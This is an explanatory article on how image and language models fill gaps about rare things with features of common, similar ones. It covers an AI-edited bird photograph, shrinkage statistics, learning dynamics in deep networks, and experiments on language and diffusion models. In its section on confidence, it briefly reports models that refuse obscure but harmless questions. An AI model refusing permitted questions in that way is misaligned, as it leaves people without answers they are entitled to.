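# How image and language models fill gaps about rare things with features of common, similar things

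## What feature borrowing is and why it is often a good guess

Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from large collections of text and pictures in which a few things appear often and most appear rarely. When someone asks a model about something rare, the answer often includes details from something similar but far more common. For example, the model might give an obscure writer the nationality her surname suggests, or a rarely photographed bird the plumage of a popular one. We can call this feature borrowing, and the borrowed details are often correct.

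Feature borrowing failed in a case that reached the news in July 2026. A photograph uploaded to iNaturalist, a website where the public records plants and animals, appeared to show a red-winged blackbird in Brazil, far from the species' North American home. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* reports that the bird was really an epaulet oriole, a common South American species, and that the photographer had asked an AI platform to make the picture "look better". An epaulet oriole has a yellow shoulder patch, and the edit had removed the yellow, according to Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research*. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, and his co-authors then tried to reproduce the error by giving Google's Gemini a genuine photograph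 of the oriole with much the same instruction. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* reports that the new picture seemed to have a red flare on the wing.

The Chinese science outlet 果壳 (Guokr), in *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), points to the supply of pictures as the reason for the blackbird. Red-winged blackbirds are numerous, tame, striking and popular with photographers, while few pictures exist of the oriole, which lives in the Guiana highlands and the Amazon lowlands. Lees and his co-authors also name this imbalance as a possible cause, but nobody outside Google can count the two birds in Gemini's training data to check.

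Training data has a *head* of a few concepts that appear often and a *long tail* of many concepts that each appear rarely. A *rare target* is a concept from the long tail that a question or prompt is about, such as the epaulet oriole, which is rare in the data but common in its own forests. Its *common neighbour* is a similar concept that appears far more often in training, in this case the red-winged blackbird. *Feature borrowing* means giving the rare target a feature that the model learned from a common neighbour or from the category they share. Shoulder colour is a *distinguishing feature*, meaning that the two birds differ on it, so borrowing it gives a wrong answer. An *exception* is a member of a category that lacks a feature typical of the category, such as the penguin, a bird that cannot fly.

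*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that the literature has no single agreed definition of rare knowledge, although most definitions are based on frequency. It also notes that web text roughly follows a power law, with a small fraction of facts taking up much of the space. Any cut-off for rarity is therefore a choice. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of small models with fully known training data, uses a cut-off of 100 passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Larger models learned more of the facts above that cut-off, but size made little difference below it.

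Pictures of living things have an even longer tail of rare subjects. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) cites more than 10 million species, many with only a handful of curated photographs, and describes general image models producing realistic pictures of the wrong species. That fits borrowing but doesn't establish it, because the wrong species may not be a common relative of the right one. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to describing borrowing. It argues that image models bind concepts to their usual attributes because unusual ones hardly appear in training.

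Feature borrowing is easy to overlook when it gives the right answer. The oriole and the blackbird belong to the same family, and both are mostly black, so a model that filled in a blurred oriole's body with the features of blackbirds would get the colour right.

### Why borrowing is usually a good bet

In an invented group of related bird species, 95% have a pale ring around the eye. If someone discovers another species in the group, the sensible guess, before any photographs arrive, is that it has the ring too. If two photographs then show no ring, how far the guess should move depends partly on how often photographs miss a ring that is there, which can happen if the light is poor or the bird is young.

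A standard answer is to treat knowledge of the group as if it were a stock of earlier observations. Suppose it counts as 20 of them, 19 with the ring and 1 without. New sightings go into the same tally, and the estimated chance that the next sighting shows a ring is

(19 + sightings with the ring) / (20 + all sightings).

Two sightings without a ring give 19/22, or about 86%. The estimate has hardly moved, even though both sightings of this species are evidence against a ring. After 18 such sightings it is exactly one half. After 200 it is 19/220, about 9%, and the group has little effect. Statisticians use the term *shrinkage* for pulling an estimate based on few observations toward the average of a larger group. The pull weakens as observations accumulate. With two sightings, the species' own record gets 2/22 of the weight, about 9%, and with 200 it gets 91%.

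An estimate so slow to change is worth accepting because it is more accurate on average over many species. Suppose the species in the group vary in the way the tally of 19 to 1 implies, and error is the squared gap between the estimate and how often a species truly shows the ring. With two sightings of each species, estimates that take the sightings at face value have 11 times the average error of the shrunken estimates. With 200 sightings of each, they have only 1.1 times the average error. The ratio is (20 + *n*)/*n* for *n* sightings of each species.

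Shrinking the estimate toward similar species makes it worse for exceptions. If the new species truly never has a ring, the naive count of zero out of two was exactly right and the shrunken estimate of 86% is badly wrong. More sightings would correct the estimate, but a rare target has few by definition.

The estimate also depends heavily on the number 20, which treats a single sighting as weak evidence. Someone who knew that either all members of a species have eye-rings or none do, and that the two photographs were clear, should give the group far less weight. If the same 95% counts as a tenth of one observation, two sightings without a ring bring the estimate below 5%. So borrowing can be too strong even when some borrowing is reasonable. The oriole edit looks like an example, since the photograph was evidence about the bird's shoulder, but the output matched the blackbirds anyway.

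The statistical case for borrowing dates to the 1950s, when Charles Stein showed that estimating three or more quantities separately is not the best way to keep their total error down. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple rule that pulls all the estimates toward a common centre. The rule lowers the expected total squared error even when the quantities are unrelated, although it can make individual estimates worse. Empirical Bayes methods use the data to set both the centre and the strength of the pull. Engineers who built language models from word counts faced the same problem with phrases that never occurred in their text. A count of zero would have given such a phrase a probability of zero, so the engineers smoothed the counts, often by borrowing from shorter, more common phrases.

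A neural network does not keep such a tally, and the formula is an analogy for what training does to it, though training tends to instil shared features before exceptions. Still, the trade shows up in real models. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) asked language models about grammar, such as whether a language puts numerals before or after nouns. They used 24 languages that none of their models could recognise from a sample of text, and took the right answers from Grambank, an expert-compiled database. Always giving the answer that is most common among the world's languages gets 74.8% of the 3,775 questions right. Neither of the two models in this test, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, did better.

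The models did much worse on the 952 questions where the most common value is wrong. Given only a language's name, Gemma 4 answered 41.0% of these correctly and Qwen3.6 46.6%, against roughly 84% and 76% on the remaining questions (calculated from the overall scores). A model that always gave the majority answer would have scored zero on the exceptions, so neither model was doing only that. But when Zhang and colleagues added 16 translated sentences in the language, which are real evidence about it, accuracy on the exceptions fell to 36.7% and 35.5%. Some of the features may not show in so small a sample, which could explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell.

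Another of their experiments suggests where such answers may come from. They disguised text in 127 languages with a cipher, so that the models could hardly ever recognise the languages, and varied the language of the translations. With translations in Japanese, which puts its verbs last, Gemma 4 classed 74% of the languages that do not put verbs last as ones that do, compared with 15% without any translations. The answers shifted towards the grammar of a familiar language, but that language came from the prompt and not from training, so this effect is related to feature borrowing rather than an example of it.

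### Other failures that look similar

Four failures besides feature borrowing can make models get details about rare things wrong in similar ways, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes a model makes something up. *HAD* (2025), a system for detecting false statements in generated text, calls a concept, name or object with no real-world basis a "fabricated entity". Invention differs from borrowing in having no identifiable source, but it can be hard to judge whether there is one. When 果壳 tested editing tools on a photograph of a sooty-headed bulbul, an Asian bird with dark brown eyes, one tool produced red eyes and facial feathers that seemed to come from the red-whiskered bulbul, which looks like borrowing. Another tool produced bright yellow eyes, which have no obvious source in a similar species. They may still have been borrowed, since failing to find a source is weak evidence that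 none exists. Naming the species in the prompt made the eyes more accurate, but the new picture extended the red patch under the tail down the legs.

Feature borrowing is nearly the opposite of copying, in which a model reproduces one particular training example, such as a photograph or a paragraph, more or less intact. A model that borrows takes a feature that many examples share and attaches it to something else, so it can produce an image of a bird that has never been photographed.

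A model can also repeat a widespread misconception. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. No neighbour is involved: people have written the false statement about the wall itself, many times over, and the model learned it. Telling this apart from invention takes a search of the training data, and Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, carried out such searches. They sorted errors by whether the training text held the correct fact, held an incorrect one (or a correct one out of context), or held neither, in which case they concluded that the model had over-generalised. Software packages that do not exist look like pure invention. Yet of 29 such package names from the model Llama-3-70B, 21 occurred in a large collection of web text, some of them as names for files inside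 somebody's own project. (The collection was a stand-in, because Llama's actual training data is not public.)

Feature borrowing doesn't fit neatly into any one of these classes. Over-generalisation is the obvious choice, but a model may still answer with features of similar things when the correct fact appeared twice in its training data, as in the eye-ring example. Ravichander and colleagues found that when models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the web text. Finding the correct fact in the training data therefore does not rule out borrowing.

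Finally, a model may confuse two things because their names are the same or nearly the same, rather than because the things are alike. Singapore Birds' *New AI tools will change birding* describes an image model that drew an Oriental magpie when prompted for an Oriental magpie-robin. The similar names may have caused the error, but both birds are black and white, so their likeness may have contributed. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested the effect of names more cleanly by giving models slightly altered names of famous people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the altered name to the famous person 66.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 79.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%. For wholly artificial names, the same models answered that they knew the person 5% to 20% of the time. Some of the matching of altered names is reasonable, since a name one letter away from a celebrity's is often a typing error.

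### Whether an answer is right, and where it came from

A language model asked where Astrid Lindgren was born will answer Sweden. It may have learned this from text about Lindgren, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The answer is correct either way. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that correct answers are poor evidence of stored facts.

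An answer is *recalled* if it rests on data about the target itself, and *inferred* if it rests on data about similar things. A recalled answer can still be false, as with the Great Wall, and an inferred answer is usually true when the target is typical. Inference is more likely to fail for someone like Tove Jansson, who wrote in Swedish and has a Swedish name but was born in Helsinki. A model with no training data about her would probably answer Sweden, by the same reasoning that worked for Lindgren. The distinction therefore matters even when the answers are right, because ten correct answers about typical cases give no assurance about an eleventh case if the model inferred all ten.

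In practice the two overlap, since an estimate that gives 9% of its weight to the target's own record is mostly inference but not entirely. Researchers who want clear examples have to look for extreme cases. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shallow cues, such as the sound of a name or a word shared by the subject and the answer. In 365 cases the subject was so obscure, going by visits to its Wikipedia page, that the model had probably not memorised the fact. These are indirect judgements about an old model, so the exact share deserves little weight.

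Their more persuasive method was to ask about people they had made up. No training text can contain facts about someone who does not exist, so a model must infer any answer it gives. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three candidates for at least five different wordings of the question. GPT-2 XL gave enough confident answers about the made-up people to fill a collection of 8,352 examples.

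### Confidence and how to score it

*Confidence* is a number that expresses how likely an answer is to be correct. A model can state it in words ("I am 90% sure"), or researchers can use the probability that the model assigns to its answer. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answer comes back. Repeating the question catches errors that change between attempts, but it misses what *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls stubborn hallucinations, which are false answers that a model gives every time. A model could plausibly make such errors when it strongly associates a rare thing with a similar, common one.

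*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes a hundred forecasts at 70% confidence, about seventy should come true. *Expected calibration error* measures how far confidence and accuracy differ. Researchers group answers by similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

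*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a warning signal separates wrong answers from correct ones. It is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for identifying which borrowed features are wrong. In the eye-ring example, suppose a model says with 95% confidence that each of 100 species nobody has sighted has the ring, and 95 of them do. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives the five wrong answers the same confidence as the 95 right ones.

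The remaining option is *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know." Models have often been poor at this. Badhe and colleagues describe how models commonly answer questions about rare topics with fluent false statements, when admitting uncertainty would be better. Ravichander and colleagues tested models on requests that they should refuse, such as describing a meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped. GPT-4 complied 29% of the time, and most of the other models, all from 2024 or earlier, did worse. But training can also make models abstain too often, and Badhe and colleagues report models that refuse obscure but harmless questions. Abstaining on all 100 species would avoid five wrong answers but also lose 95 right ones.

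## Why training learns shared features before exceptions

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors across all of its data. A feature that a thousand things share accounts for far more of those errors than a feature that only one has, so we should expect the network to learn the shared feature first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this exactly for networks simple enough to solve on paper. Their equations also show that, before a network learns the right answers, it can give a thing a feature that the thing never had in any training example.

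### A network simple enough to solve

The network is given an item's label, such as *canary*, and trained to output the item's features, such as *can move* and *can fly*. The labels have nothing in common with each other, so the network has to learn from the features that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak.

The network has one hidden layer between input and output, with a set of weights on either side of it. Saxe and colleagues call this network deep and compare it with a shallow network, in which a single set of weights connects labels directly to features. Both networks are linear, which means they only multiply by weights and add. A shallow linear network can compute anything a deep one can, but the two learn differently.

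If each training step is small, learning depends on averages over the data and very little on single examples. The important average is the input-output correlation matrix, a table of how strongly each item is associated with each feature. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table into *modes*. Each mode pairs a contrast between items, such as animals versus plants, with the features that vary with it. The mode's strength, called its singular value, reflects how much of the table it explains.

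The worked example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the version that Saxe and colleagues simulated, all four share one feature, the two animals share another and the two plants share a third. Each item also has a feature of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Leaving out a common scaling factor, the mode for what all four share has a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The mode that separates animals from plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The modes that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose each have a strength of 1. The broader modes are stronger because they involve more items and features.

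Every mode starts at some tiny strength ε, because the network's initial weights are small and random, and grows toward its full strength *s*. In the deep network, the correction to each set of weights is proportional to the current size of the other set. Growth therefore feeds on itself, like compound interest. If *a* is the mode's current strength, it changes according to

τ × d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

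where τ is a constant that sets the time scale. The mode stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and levels off at *s*. The time it takes to come within ε of full strength is about

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

If ε = 0.01, a mode of strength 10 takes about 0.69τ to learn, because ln(1000) is 6.9 and the strength divides it by 10. A mode of strength 1 takes about 4.6τ, nearly seven times as long, because ln(100) is 4.6 and the divisor is 1. If training stopped after one τ, the strong mode would be fully learned and the weak one would have reached only 7% of its full strength.

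In the shallow network, the rule is τ × d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, and the learning time is τ ln(*s*/ε). The same two modes take 6.9τ and 4.6τ. The stronger one takes longer because it has further to go, but at any moment both have covered the same fraction of the distance (apart from their tiny starting values). So depth is what makes the network learn strong patterns early and weak ones late.

Saxe and colleagues then showed that data with a family-tree structure always produces this ordering. They generated features by passing them down a branching tree, with a small chance of change at each branch, as in evolution. Broad distinctions near the top of the tree have larger singular values than fine ones near the bottom. Learning time at each level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches there, so if every branch splits into four, each level takes about twice as long to learn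 as the one above it.

Networks learn stronger distinctions first, though, and the distinctions between broad categories aren't always the strongest. Saxe and colleagues constructed cases in which the groups within a broad category differ so much that the network learns the finer distinction first. A network could therefore learn an exception early if the exception differs sharply enough from its category on enough features.

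### False features partway through training

Children sometimes believe things that nobody could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. These beliefs were hard to explain with theories that treat learning as a steady build-up of observations, because worms have no bones to observe. Saxe and colleagues call the equivalent error in a network an *illusory correlation*, and their example is a network predicting that a salmon can fly.

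The network's value for any feature of any item is a sum of contributions, one from each mode. These are the contributions to *can fly* once every mode has reached full strength, where 1 means that the item flies and 0 that it doesn't:

| Mode | Strength | Canary | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
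| Canary against salmon | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the network learned the modes strictly one at a time, the salmon's value for flying would go from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.5, and then back to 0. The 0.25 is the average for all four items, one of which flies, and the 0.5 is the average for the two animals. Until the network can tell the animals apart, it gives both the animal average. Shrinkage gives the same answer for a species that nobody has observed, but here the data about salmon was present from the start and the network had not yet learned from it.

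In practice, the network's learning of different modes overlaps, which weakens the effect. The salmon's value peaks at about 0.30 with a starting strength of 0.01, and at about 0.43 with 0.0001. If two modes differ in strength by a small amount Δ, the illusion lasts for roughly τΔ ln(*s*/ε)/*s*², so it lasts longer when the shared pattern is much stronger than the distinguishing one. The network's total error never rises throughout this process. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves in the direction that reduces total error fastest, which can temporarily make a few answers worse.

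Shallow networks never show illusory correlations, because all of their modes cover the same fraction of the distance at the same time. Every prediction therefore moves in a straight line from its starting value to its final one. For the salmon, the contributions of +0.25, +0.25 and −0.5 grow in proportion, so they always cancel. Each label in a shallow network has its own weights, so learning about canaries can't affect salmon. In the deep network, canaries and salmon share the weights between the hidden layer and the features. Shallow networks are only guaranteed to avoid illusory correlations when the labels have nothing in common. Photographs of two similar birds overlap as inputs, so even a single layer of weights would carry features from one to the other.

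The theory also covers an item introduced after the network has been trained on familiar ones. Suppose the network learns that a "blick" can move, and only the weights from the new label to the hidden layer change. The network then fills in the blick's other features by borrowing from the familiar items, according to how closely each feature goes with moving. In the four-item example, it would give the blick a value of 0.5 for flying, the same as the animal average.

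### What rarity does to the signal

The correlation table averages over training examples, so an item that makes up 1% of the examples contributes 1% of the weight. Features that the item shares with common neighbours still get a strong signal, because they also appear in the neighbours' examples. Features unique to the item appear only in its own few examples, so their modes are weak and the network learns them late.

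That step goes beyond the equations Saxe and colleagues solved, which assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and all equally strong. Unequal frequencies break this assumption. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general formula. A mode still grows at a speed that depends on *s*, but it levels off at *s*/*d*, where *d* measures how strongly the corresponding input appears in the data. In the simplest case, an item shares no features with anything else. Making it 100 times rarer divides both *s* and *d* by 100, so the network reaches the same answer but takes 100 times as long.

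The formula applies only if the similarities among inputs and the similarities among outputs line up in a particular way. When a rare item shares some features with a common one, these similarities generally don't line up that way. The modes then affect each other as they grow, and it is unclear whether networks still learn them in sequence, according to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of this theory. Rubruck and colleagues solved one unequal case exactly, in which one of two items appears twice as often as the other. Early in training, the predictions lean heavily toward the common item. They also found that both networks and people who practised a similar task over three days start by giving the average answer, whatever the input.

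Experiments suggest that training also learns shared features first outside the cases that can be solved mathematically. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image classifier on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. It could tell the common digits from each other by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the rare digits apart until step 183. When they gave the rare digits more weight in training, the classifier learned all these distinctions by about step 70. Both runs used the same amount of data, so the weighting caused the change in speed. In their mathematical model, the delay grows with the square root of the imbalance. This is milder than in the 100-fold example because the model gives each training example its own adjustable representation.

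The middle stage of that experiment resembles feature borrowing. Between steps 150 and 183, the classifier could recognise that a digit was one of the rare ones but could not identify which one, so it had the features the rare digits share but not those that distinguish them.

### Group statistics first, in a language model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used a setup closer to a real chatbot than a linear network trained on a table of items and features. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, chosen at random so that the model could not work out one from another.

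The model quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its performance then stopped improving at exactly the level that an ideal guesser would reach from those frequencies alone. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which fits the idea that a model needs several examples about the same person before it can learn that the facts belong to that person.

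When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the plateau became shorter, apparently because the model could develop its recall mechanism on the frequent ones. But the model then learned more slowly about the people who appeared least often. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by starting training with a subset of the people and adding the rest later.

These experiments confirm that a transformer learns group statistics before individual facts. They don't test whether it fills gaps about one person with facts about a similar person, because none of the invented people in the data was more similar to one person than to another.

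### LECAT: categories, contexts and phrasing

*LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested how language models handle the typical features of categories, including when those features should not apply. It used 199 category-feature pairs, such as lemons and yellow. Of these, 100 came from studies of what people say about objects, nationalities and the sexes, and 99 came from what the models tended to generate. The models were ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion, all with public training data.

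For each pair, they measured how close the feature word came to being the model's most likely next word, first after the plain category ("Airplanes are") and then after versions with added context. A model that understood the feature should rate *fast* about as likely for red airplanes as for airplanes in general, more likely for airplanes with strong engines, less likely for airplanes with broken engines, and least likely for "slow airplanes". The pass rate is the share of pairs for which a model got a given comparison right, and chance is about 50%.

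| What should happen | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The plain category scores at least about as high as one with an irrelevant context | 71.4% for Pythia-14M, rising to 95.5% for Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B |
| A strengthening context scores higher than the plain category | 81.9% for Pythia-14M, falling to 51.3% for Pythia-6.9B and 49.7% for OLMo-3-32B |
| An irrelevant context scores higher than a weakening one | 44.7% to 58.3% across all models |
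| A weakening context scores higher than a contradictory one | 10.1% to 24.1% across all models |

A model that had only memorised the phrase "airplanes are fast" would pass the irrelevant-context test, because any added word would disturb the phrase. The larger models' better results on this test may therefore not be real progress. Mun and colleagues suspect that these models are relying on memorised phrases, because they also stopped responding to strengthening contexts. The failures on contradictory contexts may be partly an artefact of the wording. "Slow airplanes are" mentions speed, which could make *fast* more likely as the next word even in a model that understands airplanes.

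The contexts that should weaken a typical feature matter most for feature borrowing. A broken engine, for example, is evidence that an airplane's typical feature is missing. Yet models scored the typical feature lower in such contexts than with an irrelevant detail only about half the time. OLMo-3-32B also fell in this range, despite having more than two thousand times as many parameters as the smallest Pythia. LECAT is indirect evidence about rare members of a category, because it shows typical features persisting in contexts where they should weaken, and an airplane with a broken engine is not a rare kind of airplane.

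Mun and colleagues also looked for causes in the training data by having a language model classify how passages expressed each pair. Models tended to do worse on pairs that the data stated verbatim, as a bare rule, and better on pairs where it tied the feature to a strengthening context. These correlations were weak. Only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and neither involved verbatim repetition. Models scored badly on blueberries and antioxidants, where 67% of the passages just repeated the claim, but pairs like this also differ in many other ways.

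In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories, mixed with stories about two invented categories. Each category had a rule: valins are poor, and pezzdens are fast. One copy was trained only on category stories that repeated the rule verbatim. Another was trained on a random mixture of verbatim rules, varied individuals, exceptions, and contexts that strengthened or weakened the feature.

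Training on verbatim repetition produced a rigid rule. The plain category scored at least as high as the category with an irrelevant context in 90% of comparisons, but a strengthening context raised the score in only 3%. The mixture passed 62% of the irrelevant-context comparisons and had the highest overall pass rate of any training set, at 51% against 47% for repetition. Training only on exceptions gave the lowest overall pass rate and largely erased the rule, with the irrelevant-context pass rate falling to 17%. Ordering the mixture from easy to hard did not help.

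This experiment is causal evidence because Mun and colleagues chose each copy's training text, but the advantage of mixed phrasing is only four points. Their margins of error come from saved versions within training runs and don't measure how much a fresh run would differ. A note in their appendix also says that the mixed-phrasing models made one pass through a larger set of stories while the others made four passes through a smaller set, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

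The test probably measures sensitivity to wording as well as knowledge of the category. Every copy ranked irrelevant contexts above weakening ones at least 86% of the time, even the copy that had never read about any weakening context and so couldn't have learned what one is. A long phrase such as "valins with a lot of coins" probably lowers the score of whatever word usually follows "valins", which would also explain why strengthening contexts almost never raised that score.

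### Whether more training corrects the error

According to the theory, more training corrects the error. The network stops predicting that salmon can fly once it learns the weak mode, and in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, the network reaches the same end state with or without extra weight on rare classes. If this is right, a borrowed feature is a sign that training stopped too early for that item.

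But in the theory, the correction sometimes never comes. Saxe and colleagues found that when the data is noisy, a network can learn a category only if the category has enough items and features to stand out from the noise. In a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, at one particular noise level, the number of items in the category times the number of features they share has to exceed about 1,265. The network can therefore learn a category of 40 objects with 40 shared features, but it never learns one of 30 objects with 30 shared features, however long it trains.

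More training can also worsen a model's answers about people missing from its data. During the plateau, the model that Zucchet and colleagues trained predicted unknown people's attributes using the overall frequencies, which is the best possible prediction without information about them. As soon as it began to learn facts about the people in its data, it became overconfident about unknown people and gave them specific wrong attributes, though it was still less confident about them than about people in the data.

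The best evidence on real text comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France appears three times as often in the training text. Early in training, small models with 163 million parameters chose whichever name appeared more often in that text. Later they tended to choose the name in a particular position in the question, and finally, if the data contained enough examples of the comparison, they answered correctly. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each name appeared, the early preference for common names became much weaker and correct answers came sooner, so the unequal frequencies were a cause of the error. In observational evidence from checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with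 up to 32 billion parameters, the same phases appeared in the same order, although not every phase appeared for every task and size.

Choosing the more familiar name is a cruder error than borrowing a feature, but both errors arise because some things appear more often than others in the training data. In the small models, the preference for the familiar name peaked around step 200 and had mostly faded by step 1,000. Chan and colleagues found that the models were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more common name. When comparisons made up only 0.01% of the training text, the models never learned to answer correctly.

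## Image generators trained on rare and common classes together

When an image generator borrows a feature, the feature is visible in the picture. Many image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, software adds random noise to a photograph in small steps, often a thousand of them, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture, the step number and a label such as *truck*. To produce a new truck, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the estimated noise. The picture's broad layout settles before its details. Many models also use *guidance*, in which the network estimates the noise with and without the label and the model exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the label more closely. The same network handles every label, so what it learns from airplanes can affect its pictures of trucks, just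 as canaries affected salmon in the deep linear network.

### CORAL and the overlap between classes

In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on collections with both rare and common classes. They too call the failure they found feature borrowing. Their main dataset is a thinned version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. It has 5,000 images of airplanes but 50 of trucks, and each class in between has about 60% as many images as the one before.

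The network is a U-Net, which compresses a picture through successively narrower layers and then expands it again. Earlier work had found that the narrowest layer, the *bottleneck*, reflects what a picture shows. Rodriguez and colleagues passed real photographs through their trained networks, recorded the bottleneck's output, and plotted it with t-SNE, which arranges complex data on a flat map while trying to keep close neighbours together. In a network trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-10, the classes formed moderately separate clusters, but in one trained on the thinned version, the rare classes lay inside the clusters of common ones. They attribute this to common classes dominating the changes to the network's weights.

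The overlap seems to come more from imbalance than from having only 50 trucks to learn from. Rodriguez and colleagues tested this by training networks on balanced collections with fewer and fewer images of every class. The points on the map scattered, but no class merged with another. With 50 images per class, the model produced near-copies of its training photographs, occasionally mirrored. The trucks overlapped with another class when the 50 truck images were mixed with thousands of other pictures.

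However, the two networks may have been trained on each truck image a different number of times. Rodriguez and colleagues report training for 150,000 steps on their CIFAR datasets, with 128 images per step. At that length, a network is trained on each image in the thinned collection about 1,500 times. If training on the small balanced collection lasted as long, the network was trained on each of its 500 images about 38,000 times. Training on each truck 25 times as often could encourage copying by itself. A fairer test would change only the other classes, keeping the number of trucks and the amount of training on each one the same.

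### Pushing the classes apart

The remedy in CORAL is a second penalty during training, called a contrastive loss. A small extra layer turns the bottleneck's output for each picture into a list of numbers, *z*, scaled to a fixed length. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the similarity of two pictures. For a picture *i* and another picture *p* of the same class, the penalty is

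−log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₛ/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other pictures in the training batch and τ, about 0.1, sets how sharply the penalty responds to similarity. The penalty is small when a picture resembles its own class much more than it resembles everything else. Training therefore pulls pictures of one class together and pushes different classes apart. The penalty counts about 3.5 times as much for nearly clean pictures as for pure noise, in which no class is visible.

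Trucks are pushed more than they are pulled. If batches are random, only about one in ten contains two or more trucks, so there is rarely a second truck to pull the first one towards.

Rodriguez and colleagues compared CORAL with a plain diffusion model and two earlier remedies. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the first, class-balancing diffusion, in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models*. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the second, oriented calibration, in *Long-Tailed Diffusion Models with Oriented Calibration*. The main score was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where lower is better. It measures the difference between real and generated pictures in the average and spread of the features that an image classifier detects.

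| Dataset | Plain model | Class-balancing | Oriented calibration | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 to 50 images per class | 6.17 | 5.62 | 7.01 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 to 5 | 13.05 | 12.74 | 12.80 | 11.03 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 to 5 | 7.70 | 6.02 | 6.78 | 5.37 |
| Portraits in five hair-colour classes | 10.28 | 8.74 | – | 8.12 |
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 3.84 | 3.61 | – | 3.30 |
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 3.91 | 3.37 | – | 2.86 |

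CORAL had the best score on every dataset, but it helped about as much when no class was rare. Its FID was 14% below the plain model's on both the balanced CIFAR-10 and the version with 50 trucks. On CIFAR-100 it was 27% lower with balanced data and 30% lower with thinned data. If the penalty worked mainly by protecting rare classes from common ones, the gain should have been much smaller on balanced data. In the version with only five trucks, CORAL improved the score for trucks by about 12%, compared with 15% for all classes together. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because FID depends on how many pictures and how much variety go into it.)

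FID is also a poor measure of borrowing. An overall FID ignores labels, so it would not change if a model swapped the hair colours of two classes that it drew equally often. The classifier used to compute FID also has its own biases. The portraits would allow a direct test of borrowing, since hair colour defines each class and the most common colour has nearly 15 times as many images as the rarest. Rodriguez and colleagues show portraits from the other methods with the wrong hair colour for their label, but they don't count how often this happened.

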